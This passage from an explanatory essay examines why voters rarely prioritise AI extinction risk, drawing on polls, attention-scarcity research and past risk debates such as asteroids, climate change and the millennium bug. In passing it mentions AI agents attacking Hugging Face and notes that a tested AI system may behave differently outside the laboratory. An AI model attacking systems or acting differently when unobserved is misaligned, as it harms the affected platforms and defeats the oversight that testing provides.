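People who do rank AI as important are often thinking of something other than extinction. Data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI companies need to train and run their systems, were one of the most visible AI issues of the 2026 campaign. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their area, including 48% who opposed it strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Pew found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, while 8% like such leaders.

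On election night, CBS News (2026) reported that majorities in every state with a close Senate race opposed a data centre in their community. CBS helped commission the AP Voter Poll, so the CBS figures may come from some of the same interviews.

Work is another everyday concern. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In the AP Voter Poll, about six in ten voters said AI would do more to hurt society than help it. The news report on the poll connects this to fears about jobs and a financial bubble that could damage retirement savings, but doesn't mention extinction.

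Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs think AI's dangers stay theoretical for voters who don't see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already had the most effect. This fits their explanation, though voters may have other reasons to protect factory jobs.

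People can also take action against a proposed data centre. A resident can speak at a planning meeting, and a candidate for the county council can promise to vote against the building. If they win, everyone can see that it wasn't built. Nobody can campaign against extinction in that way, because no local decision would prevent it and no one could see that the campaign had worked.

The share of voters who prioritize AI is therefore a poor measure of how many prioritize the risk of extinction. In The Argument's poll, at most about 2% of voters could have put AI among their top two issues because they thought extinction was likely. A few more may have done so because they thought the chance was smaller, such as 10%, but still alarming enough.

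### Attention as a scarce resource

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce. A world rich in information is therefore short of attention.

On this view, a campaigner can publish another essay warning about AI for almost nothing, but each reader has to give up ten minutes that she could have spent on something else. The dentist may have read less about extinction since 2023 simply because there is so much more to read about AI.

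In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk applied a similar idea to public life. Social problems compete for attention in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations and campaign groups. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, because a newspaper has limited pages and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Individuals also have limited time, money and "surplus compassion", the sympathy they have left after dealing with their own troubles. The number of problems a society treats as urgent therefore depends on the capacity of its arenas rather than the number of serious problems it faces.

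Hilgartner and Bosk thought that problems get more attention in public arenas if they are dramatic and new, and if they fit a society's culture and the interests of powerful groups. Extinction is dramatic, and in May 2023 the warning was new to most people. But an editor who ran the extinction statement on the front page couldn't run it again the next week, whereas data centres and layoffs keep producing new stories, each about a different town or company.

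Different accounts of the problem also compete within a single subject. AI can be seen as a problem of jobs, electricity, children, bias or extinction, and the choice affects what governments do. A retraining scheme would be a sensible response to job losses, but it would do nothing to keep a powerful system under control.

The economist Anthony Downs described how attention to an issue changes over time. In a 1972 article about the environment he set out an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

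1. A problem exists and worries some experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest fades as people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets less attention than at its peak but more than before the cycle began, partly because the organisations set up to deal with it still exist.

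The first two years after the extinction statement roughly fit Downs's cycle. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Seismic Foundation, reports that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the statement came out. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on searches. Downs's third stage fits too, because many people use AI or own shares in companies that sell it.

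Interest has since recovered. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of Americans who listed AI as a possible cause of extinction more than doubled between April 2024 and August 2026. This is consistent with Downs's cycle, since he expected issues that had been through it to regain attention from time to time. But almost any pattern of interest would be, because his stages have no fixed length. The cycle is more useful as a warning against assuming the attention AI got in autumn 2026 will last.

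### Does a new worry push out an old one?

People might also have a limited amount of worry, so that becoming more worried about one danger makes them less worried about others. The psychologist Elke Weber developed this "finite pool of worry" hypothesis to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Early studies seemed to support it, since concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. If the hypothesis is right, people who are anxious about rent and petrol prices have little worry left for AI.

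The Covid pandemic was a severe test of the idea that new worries displace old ones, because it gave almost everyone a new worry at once. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness "for you and your family", the average fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents had become slightly more likely to agree that climate change was real and that humans were causing it. When asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

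Over the same period, people talked about climate change much less. In the year before the pandemic, the word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of the British tweets the team collected. From March to August 2020 it appeared in 0.064%, while "covid" appeared in 1.5%.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), including Weber herself, found a similar result in the United States, Italy and China, using surveys, Twitter posts and news coverage, in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*. As attention to Covid and worry about it increased, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

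Neither study is conclusive. Evensen and colleagues measured how serious people thought climate change was, which isn't quite the same as how anxious they felt. School strikes, Australian wildfires and a new British climate law also made news between their two surveys and may have offset a fall in concern. But the two studies used different methods and reached the same main conclusion, that worry can stay much the same while attention falls sharply.

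Competition for time may explain much of why people who worry about AI give it little sustained attention. Worry is a standing opinion that a person can report whenever asked, but she can't spend the same evening reading about AI and looking for a cheaper flat. In the autumn of 2026, American voters were preoccupied with prices and a war with Iran, but most people in the Quinnipiac poll still worried about AI and human survival.

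A new crisis may displace worry about AI more easily than worry about climate change, however. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry over about ten years. Most people began hearing about extinction from AI only in 2023, so their opinions are probably less settled. Researchers could test this by questioning the same people about AI before and after the next large crisis.

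### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The finite pool also matters for the Distraction Argument, the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is causing now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, most of them American and 1,500 of them British.

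In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style would not vary between the groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

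In the first experiment, reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. It also raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the increases were smaller, at 0.25 and 0.12 points, and the 0.12-point increase could easily be due to chance. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

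One result pointed the other way: in the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look like real effects by luck. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the usual standard for significance. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was also compatible with no effect. They therefore report no consistent evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms.

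In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones. The main results are based on ratings that people gave after reading a few headlines once. Participants could rate every danger highly, just as Pew's respondents could call every issue very important, so the ratings measure something closer to worry than to attention.

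Critics who make the Distraction Argument are often more concerned with institutions than with individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to treat AI as human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but says they don't settle what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

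Suppose a parliamentary committee has one afternoon for AI. If it spends the afternoon on extinction, it won't hear about biased hiring software, even if every member worries about both. But warnings about extinction might persuade the committee to give AI a second afternoon and drop a session on something else. Experiments on newspaper readers can't show which of these outcomes is more common. Somebody would have to count hearings, grants and news stories over several years.

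### Which warnings move people to act?

Campaigners who want the public to demand rules for AI have a practical reason to care whether people pay attention to it. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The team concluded that warnings about extinction had failed to mobilise people, and then tested what might work better.

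Researchers tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the strongest and the weakest. Each person saw each message about three times, which gave the researchers enough comparisons to score all 18.

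Of the six themes, jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

This kind of test only ranks messages against each other. The dentist might be willing to sign a petition for any of the four messages she sees, but she still has to pick one as the weakest. The test also included only three messages about extinction, and a different set might have done better. In the mental health theme, one unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average. People were also predicting their own behaviour, and it is easier to say you would write to a representative than to do it.

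The Seismic Foundation is a campaigning organisation, and it wrote the paper to work out how to mobilise the public. It believes the risk of extinction is real, so it had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose, but the result does support the strategy it recommends. The foundation attributes the result to the fear of death, people's trouble with exponential growth and the lack of anything in ordinary life to compare with an AI takeover, but concedes that it has no direct experimental evidence that any of these affects how people respond to AI. The simplest explanation may be that people know what losing a job is like and have some idea what a politician could do about it.

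The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and nearly a year before the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Extinction might do better if the test were repeated now, but the attention given to jobs and data centres in the 2026 campaign suggests that it would still face strong competition from those issues.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope to get around the problem by using the attention people already give to other issues. A campaign about chatbots and children could lead to laws requiring safety tests and independent audits, which might also help against larger dangers. They admit that the campaign could instead produce only parental controls.

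### Is it irrational to leave AI off the list?

The dentist's attention might do more good elsewhere. If she spends an evening arguing with the hospital about her father's operation, he may get it sooner, whereas worrying about AI would only make her sleep badly. It isn't irrational for people to focus on the problems they can affect, even though this often means setting aside the largest ones.

Downs made a related point about voters in a 1957 book on the economics of democracy. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter gains almost nothing by studying the issues and can rationally remain ignorant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dentist's vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and that one candidate's policies would make extinction 0.01 percentage points less likely than the other's. Suppose also that a weekend of reading would raise her chance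 of picking that candidate from 50% to 60%. The reading would then improve her own chance of survival by one in a trillion.

The calculation changes if the dentist cares about other people. Across eight billion people, the same weekend saves 0.008 lives on average, or one life for every 125 voters who give up a weekend. Many people would think that worthwhile. But the result depends heavily on the 60%. The weekend saves nobody if she still can't tell whether Hinton or LeCun is right after the reading, or if the two candidates have the same policy on AI.

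A society can also deal with a danger that most of its people rarely think about. In any of Gallup's monthly surveys from January to July 2026, no more than 1% of Americans named terrorism as the country's most important problem. The United States has large agencies that work on terrorism every day, which is one reason other people can think about something else. Simon thought an organisation could save people attention in this way, provided it took in more information than it gave out.

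AI has fewer such institutions, and their powers are disputed. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely decide what happens. Here, those include the AI companies, which have the money and staff to work on the subject all year. Americans widely support independent safety standards for AI companies, so a legislator who voted against such standards would defy most of her constituents, but few of them are likely to choose a candidate on that basis.

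## How were other distant or technological risks received?

Governments sometimes act on a danger before most people have heard of it. When Paul Slovic polled the public about asteroid impacts in the early 1990s, only a quarter had heard that impacts were a hazard, but a NASA committee had already drawn up a plan to look for dangerous asteroids.

Scientists have worried more than the public about asteroids and climate change, but less about nuclear power and genetically modified food. For nanotechnology, which group worries more depends on the hazard. People still argue about whether the millennium computer bug was ever much of a danger. People can find support in these cases for almost any view of AI.

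### Asteroids

Chapman (1998), in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, estimates that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about every 100,000 years. Somewhat larger ones could threaten civilisation. Sagan and Ostro (1994) put the threshold for a global catastrophe at about 1.5 kilometres, and thought an impact of that size would end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. *Hazard of Cosmic Impacts*, a chapter of the NASA committee's 1992 report, puts the chance of such a catastrophe in one lifetime at very roughly 1 in 10,000.

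Chapman (2003), in *How a Near-Earth Object Impact Might Affect Society*, puts the average death toll from such impacts in the hundreds per year. He compares it to the toll from earthquakes or airline crashes, although in nearly every year nobody dies from an impact. A 1 in 10,000 chance per lifetime of an impact that kills a billion people gives a higher average of 100,000 expected deaths per lifetime, or about 1,300 a year.

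A few scientists saw the danger of asteroid impacts early. The Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about it in 1941, and in the late 1960s a class of engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how they would stop an asteroid called Icarus. Chapman says their project led nowhere. Novelists took up the idea in the 1970s, and a film called *Meteor* came out in 1979. Slovic's poll suggests that three-quarters of people were still unaware of the real hazard despite this fiction. Similarly, after decades of robot films, most people did not include AI when listing possible causes of extinction.

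Scientists used craters to estimate how often objects from space hit the Earth. Geologists had long argued over whether Meteor Crater in Arizona and others like it were volcanic, until Eugene Shoemaker and others showed that falling objects had made them. Spacecraft photographed craters on Mars and Mercury, and Apollo astronauts brought back Moon rocks that geologists could date. Scientists could work out how often objects hit a patch of the Moon from its age and the number of craters on it, and from that roughly how often they hit the Earth. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues used a layer of the metal iridium in Italian rock to argue that an asteroid six miles wide had killed the dinosaurs. About ten years later geologists recognised the crater it had left in Mexico.

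Even specialists in impacts were slow to discuss the danger that impacts pose today. A NASA workshop estimated that danger in 1981, but Shoemaker, who chaired the workshop, was too busy to finish the report. In 1988 Chapman and his colleague David Morrison submitted a paper on the modern hazard to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the dinosaurs, and then let them present a poster but not give a talk.

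People laughed at warnings about asteroid impacts. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's work on near-Earth objects, recalled them responding, "Yeah, when was the last time?" in an article quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013). Astronomers called this reaction the "giggle factor", which the Los Angeles Times' *Sometimes the Sky Does Fall* describes as a tendency to snicker at asteroid warnings as if they came from Chicken Little. Columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle when he said in a speech that the hazard worried him.

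Congressional staff were the first people in government to take an interest in the risk of asteroid impacts. In 1989 Morrison briefed about 25 of them, and an association of aerospace engineers lobbied for a search for dangerous asteroids. The next year a House committee directed NASA to study how to find and deflect them. The committee reasoned that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would have extremely large consequences, so it was prudent to investigate. Many people reject this kind of reasoning about AI.

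In 1992, Morrison's committee proposed "Spaceguard", a search using six telescopes that would cost $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Over 25 years, it would find 90% of the asteroids wider than a kilometre that cross the Earth's orbit. If none of the objects found was on course to hit the Earth, as the committee expected, the estimated risk would fall by about three-quarters. Most of the remaining risk came from comets, which are harder to spot in time.

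A second workshop, on deflecting asteroids, did the cause more harm than good. It was held behind closed doors at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and one of the most prominent participants was Edward Teller, a champion of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. Reporters suspected that weapons scientists who had lost their Cold War budgets were looking for a new enemy. Some also wondered whether astronomers just wanted telescopes.

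They had reason to be suspicious. Chapman, who attended the workshop, refused to co-author its report. He says an analysis by Teller's colleague Lowell Wood was technically flawed and exaggerated the danger from very small asteroids. Carl Sagan worried that anyone able to push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. But the large asteroids were just as dangerous whatever Teller's motives were, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the hazard because of who was promoting it.

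NASA did as little as it could about the search for dangerous asteroids. The official in charge of planetary science saw the search as competition for the basic research he preferred. The agency printed few copies of the two reports and issued no press releases. In 1992 it offered $1.5 million for better searches, but less than $500,000 was left by the time it awarded the money.

Then, in July 1994, the fragments of Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter. They left black spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. Chapman thinks this made the public see the hazard as a distinct possibility rather than a theoretical curiosity. Congress asked NASA for a new search plan before the last fragments had hit. But Shoemaker was late again, and by the time his committee reported in 1995, the excitement had faded, control of the House had passed to the other party, and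 a key staff member had left. NASA advised against starting the survey because of its budget, and Congress held no hearings.

A false alarm revived the issue in March 1998, when astronomers announced that a mile-wide asteroid had a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2028, then withdrew the claim the next day. Chapman says the episode undercut public confidence in astronomers' calculations. But at House subcommittee hearings in May, members of both parties criticised NASA for neglecting the subject. Two films about impacts, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, came out that summer. By then NASA had adopted the goal of finding 90% of the potentially hazardous asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, and in July it set up an office for the work.

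In 2000 the Los Angeles Times reported that NASA was years behind on the asteroid search it had promised Congress, largely because it was spending only $2 million a year. In 2011 NASA announced that astronomers had found more than 90% of the large near-Earth asteroids, none of which was on course to hit Earth in the coming century. The warning about asteroids was correct, and the search showed that we were safer than anyone could have known beforehand.

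Chapman took part in most of these events up to 1998, so his history is one side's account of who obstructed whom. His views were moderate, though. He thought a search for asteroids was worth its cost but opposed building defences in advance. He also believed that many other hazards, such as disease and war, deserved more urgent attention, so the dentist could agree with him and still give asteroids no further thought.

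### Climate change

Scientists and the public still disagreed about climate change after nearly everyone had heard of it. In January 2015 Pew Research Center reported that 87% of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought human activity was warming the Earth, compared with 50% of American adults. A quarter of the public said there was no solid evidence of warming, compared with 3% of the scientists. More than three-quarters of the scientists and about a third of the public called climate change a very serious problem, according to GBH's *Scientists, general public have divergent views on science, report says* (2015).

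Pew surveyed the association's members, who come from every scientific field, rather than climate specialists, who agree with each other even more. It also asked the public two questions where it asked the scientists one. Neither problem is likely to explain the 37-point gap between the scientists and the public. The warming has since continued much as climate scientists predicted.

One explanation for the gap is that people don't realise how widely scientists agree. If so, telling them should help and would be cheap. Researchers have tested this many times, usually with the message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Most early experiments were American.

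*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) had 10,527 participants on six continents. Before reading anything, they thought on average that about 85% of climate scientists agreed that humans are causing climate change, and 72% of them guessed too low. The underestimate was largest in China, at 21 percentage points, and smallest in Germany, at under 8. A third of the participants then read that 97% of climate scientists agree. Another third read this and also that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The rest formed a control group.

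The 97% message greatly raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations, so a random person who had read the message would give a higher estimate than one who hadn't about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The message had much less effect on people's own belief that humans are the main cause (0.10) and on their worry (0.05). A reader would be more worried than a non-reader only about 51% of the time. The effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the evidence slightly favoured no effect.

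These results agree with earlier reviews, which combined many experiments. Someone who thinks 85% of climate scientists agree already has most of the reason she needs to believe them, so learning that the true figure is 97% shouldn't change her mind much. The effects might also have been larger in a more typical sample. The team recruited through social media, and two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, so many probably accepted climate change already. A single message may also be a weak treatment, though the team notes that repeating it might bring diminishing returns.

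Adding the word "crisis" made people no more worried and no more willing to support action than the simpler message did. One possible reason is that participants' guesses about the 88% figure were already nearly right. The study suggests another reason, that 88% may be too low to persuade people, since earlier research found that even a little apparent dissent among scientists can weaken this kind of message.

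Political identity hindered people from correcting their estimates less than Kahan's work might suggest. People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates more than others, because they started further from the truth. Among people who started with the same estimate, those on the left changed theirs more, but those on the right still moved toward the evidence.

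### Nuclear power and genetically modified food

In the 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies, including handguns, swimming and nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* reports that members of the League of Women Voters and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of a third lay group, the Active Club, ranked it eighth, and experts on risk judged it much safer than any of the lay groups did.

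The experts' ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, but laypeople's ratings followed it only loosely. To find out what else might be influencing laypeople, the researchers asked them how many more people would die in a disastrous year than in an ordinary one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in the next year. The comparison is a little unfair to the public, because "prompt" deaths exclude people who die of cancer years later.

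Participants also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether science understands it. The ratings tended to go together, and a statistical analysis reduced them to two factors. Slovic later called these dread risk, which is high for dangers that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, and unknown risk, which is high for dangers that are new, delayed or hard to observe. Participants rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on all the undesirable qualities. X-rays, which also involve radiation, seemed familiar and fairly harmless. The students' and the League members' risk ratings depended heavily on dread and deadliness, while the experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

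Extinction from AI would surely score high on both factors, but so would an asteroid strike, and people laughed at that risk. A danger's qualities may affect how frightened people are only after they start taking it seriously.

Slovic, Flynn and Layman (1991), in *Perceived risk, trust, and the politics of nuclear waste*, trace public fear of radioactive waste to images of dread dating from the discovery of radioactivity. Nuclear weapons made those images real, and careless handling of military waste created distrust. They thought nobody could quickly remove that distrust. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) argues that hazards interact with psychology, institutions and culture, so a risk that experts consider minor can have large effects on society.

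Scientists and the public still disagreed about nuclear power in surveys that Pew published in 2015, with 65% of the scientists and 45% of the public wanting more plants. No nuclear accident has promptly killed close to 10,000 people. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, but estimates of later cancer deaths start in the thousands and are still disputed. The experts have been more accurate about ordinary years, but Chernobyl and later Fukushima made laypeople's concern with disastrous years harder to dismiss.

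Scientists and the public disagreed even more about genetically modified food. Molecular biologists were the first to urge caution about genetic engineering, in the 1970s, but by the time modified crops reached shops, most opposition came from environmental and consumer groups. Pew Research Center found that 88% of scientists thought the food was generally safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults, the largest gap on any of the 13 issues it compared. Pew's *Public Opinion About Food* (2015) reports that people tended to doubt that scientists clearly understood the health effects, which may have limited the effect of scientists' reassurance.

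In a later Pew survey, 39% of Americans said that genetically modified food was worse for health than other food. *Pew survey* (2016), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, which supports crop biotechnology, called this a sharp improvement on the 57% who had said such food was unsafe. But Pew had changed the question, so we can't tell how far opinion had moved. Someone can think modified food is safe but slightly less healthy than other food, or unsafe but no worse than other food because all of it is full of pesticides.

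The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine reviewed the evidence in 2016 and found no persuasive sign that genetically modified crops had harmed people's health or the environment. Collins notes in *Do Scientists Understand Genetically Modified Foods?* that the public believed scientists were divided on the question. This was the same misunderstanding as on climate change, except that it made people more worried instead of less.

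### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices on the scale of billionths of a metre, seemed at first to follow the same pattern as nuclear power. In *Risks and nanotechnology*, Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues (2007) compared 375 laypeople with only 46 experts and found that the Swiss public was more concerned about nanotechnology than experts were.

A larger American study that year, *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007), used identically worded questions to survey 1,015 adults by telephone and 363 leading nanotechnology researchers by post. The public was more worried than the researchers about loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, unemployment and self-replicating robots, but less worried about pollution and new health problems. According to Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007), more than 30% of the researchers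 were concerned about health, compared with 20% of the public.

Researchers who worried about nanotechnology were still a minority of their profession. Scheufele explained that scientists were saying they didn't know the risks because nobody had done the research, not that they had found harm. Specialists had been discussing this lack of research for some time, and campaigners had raised it with regulators. Amazon stopped mentioning nanotechnology in its descriptions of products that contained silver nanoparticles, and hardly anyone noticed. The public had heard mostly good news about the technology, and Scheufele and colleagues remark that scientists might for once have to tell people to be more concerned.

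The self-replicating robots on the list came from the engineer Eric Drexler. In 1986 he described tiny machines that could copy themselves, and warned that if they escaped they might consume the living world and leave only "grey goo". This is one of the closest parallels to extinction from AI, because Drexler was reasoning about what a future technology could do, not from any observed harm. Of the seven risks in Scheufele's survey, it worried the fewest people. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Public and Researchers Hold Different Views of Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) puts the shares at about one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers.

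Drexler later played the scenario down, arguing that manufacturing at that scale doesn't require self-replicating machines. Nobody has built such machines, so we can't tell from the world's survival whether they would have been dangerous. The episode does suggest that people can safely drop a frightening idea when the technology it depends on has no commercial use. Companies have much stronger reasons to build powerful AI, as Carlsmith argues in his second premise.

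### The millennium bug

Programmers in the 1960s saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Newsday reports that the computer scientist Robert Bemer tried to raise the alarm in 1971, when there seemed to be plenty of time to fix the problem. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls that by the late 1990s people feared that the power would go out, water supplies would fail and their bank records would disappear, and airlines didn't know whether planes would fail in flight. No survey seems to have compared programmers' worries with the public's. Institutions did take the bug seriously, and *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) puts worldwide spending on it at hundreds of billions of dollars.

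Very little went wrong when the Y2K bug took effect on 1 January 2000. Quiggin (2005), an economist, thinks most of the spending on it was unproductive. He argues in *Y2K scare* that problems of this kind draw an excessive response from governments and large organisations, even when they have procedures to prevent waste. Managers had reason to overspend, because the bug had a fixed date and anyone who ignored it and was wrong would have lost his job, while one who spent too much could say he had been careful.

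The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* takes the opposite view, that people have drawn exactly the wrong lesson from a disaster that didn't happen. Many of the people who did the repairs agree, some only partly. One interviewee in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* thought that perhaps 70% of the concern was unfounded, but said that nobody could have known which 70% without checking. This can be read as support for the repairs, but he also couldn't remember a single fault that had taken more than five minutes to fix, which suggests that the faults were small.

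Comparing organisations that prepared for the millennium bug with those that didn't doesn't settle whether the preparation was needed. Sceptics point out that many small businesses, and some whole countries, did little and had few problems. But those who did little often used newer or simpler systems, and they benefited when software companies fixed products that everybody used. *Millennium bug* (Andrew, 2000) is still a fair summary. It concluded within a year that it was very difficult to say how narrow the escape had been, and suggested that the prophets of doom had probably helped by getting people to check their software.

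### What carries over to AI?

| Risk | Who raised the alarm | Who worried more | What changed the gap | How the warning turned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impacts | Astronomers and planetary scientists | Specialists, since most people hadn't heard of the hazard | Evidence from craters, the 1994 comet, a false alarm and two films in 1998 | Correct, but a search found no large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in the coming century |
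| Climate change | Climate scientists | Scientists | Telling people about the consensus corrects their idea of what scientists think, but hardly affects support for action | Correct: the Earth has kept warming |
| Nuclear power | Peace and environmental campaigners, and some scientists | Laypeople | Little: a 20-point gap remained on building more plants | Serious accidents, but far fewer prompt deaths than many people expected |
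| Genetically modified food | Biologists at first, then environmental and consumer groups | Laypeople | Unclear, because Pew changed its question | No persuasive evidence of harm by 2016 |
| Nanotechnology | Specialists on health and pollution, Drexler on grey goo | Researchers on health and pollution, the American public on five other risks | Unknown | Nobody has built the machines that grey goo would require |
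| Millennium bug | Computer scientists | Unknown | Institutions paid for repairs whatever the public thought | Few failures, for reasons still in dispute |

A person who always sided with the scientists would have done well on asteroids, climate change and genetically modified food, and fairly well on nuclear power. Siding with the specialists is harder on AI because they disagree so much. By 1992, estimates of the number of large asteroids were reliable to within a factor of two, while AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk range from 0% to 100%.

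Scientists could agree about asteroids because anyone who doubted the figures could recount the craters, whereas there are no past AI takeovers to count. Searching for asteroids also reduced uncertainty about the risk. Asteroids follow the same orbits whether or not anyone is looking, so once astronomers have tracked one, they can stop worrying about it for a long time. Testing an AI system is less reassuring, because the system may behave differently outside the laboratory and next year's systems will be different.

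Congress told NASA to study asteroids even though a catastrophic impact was very unlikely, so a low probability alone doesn't always keep a government from acting. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens about once every 100 million years, which is a one in a million chance per century. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, thousands of times higher. But a legislator could reasonably trust that estimate less, because it is a judgement rather than a measured frequency like the one for asteroids.

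The search for asteroids was also cheap. The whole Spaceguard plan would have cost about $300 million over 25 years, and nobody would have had to give anything up. Since January 2024, one funder has given more than two-thirds of that amount to groups working on advanced AI. Asking companies to slow or stop AI development is a harder request, and climate change is a better guide to how people respond to it. Telling people that nearly all scientists agree about climate change made almost no difference to their support for action.

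Campaigners who warn about AI have no such consensus to report. The strongest claim they could honestly make is that about half the researchers who answered a survey saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad. Whether listeners notice the 10% or the half who put the chance lower will depend on how worried they already are. If 88% agreement was too weak to add anything to a message about the climate, people may learn from the AI figure only that experts disagree. But participants in the climate study had little left to learn, and someone who assumes that no serious researcher is worried about AI would have a good deal to learn from the survey.

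The grey goo scenario, in which self-replicating robots destroy all life, should trouble people who are worried about AI, because it too was a chain of plausible steps ending in extinction. But researchers in the two fields reacted differently. Only about one nanotechnology researcher in twenty was concerned about self-replicating robots, whereas large numbers of the AI researchers who build these systems have taken the extreme scenario seriously. The surveys asked different questions, so their figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is too large to be only a matter of wording. It gives people outside AI research a reason to treat the two scenarios differently, but not enough reason to believe the AI one.

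If AI never causes a catastrophe, people will probably argue about why, as they do about the millennium bug, but with even less evidence. The bug had a deadline, after which everyone could see what had failed, and some organisations had ignored it, which allowed a rough comparison with those that had prepared. Most warnings about AI have no deadline, and there will be no world without precautions to compare with ours.

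Campaigners and sceptics can both win an argument about past risks by choosing examples whose outcomes they already know. Campaigners can cite the astronomers whom people laughed at, and sceptics can cite the millennium bug and grey goo.

Even an honest person with a good memory can misjudge how often warnings come true, because some warnings are more memorable than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specialists issued 100 serious warnings over the last century and 10 were right. If people remember all 10 of those, because disasters are memorable, but only 10 of the 90 false alarms, then half the warnings they remember came true, and they will think the next one is five times as likely to be right as it is. If false alarms make better stories, people will err in the other direction. The six cases here all became famous enough for someone to study, so the dentist can't use the share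 that came true to estimate how likely the warning about AI is to be right.

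## Does learning more, or seeing accidents, change people's minds?

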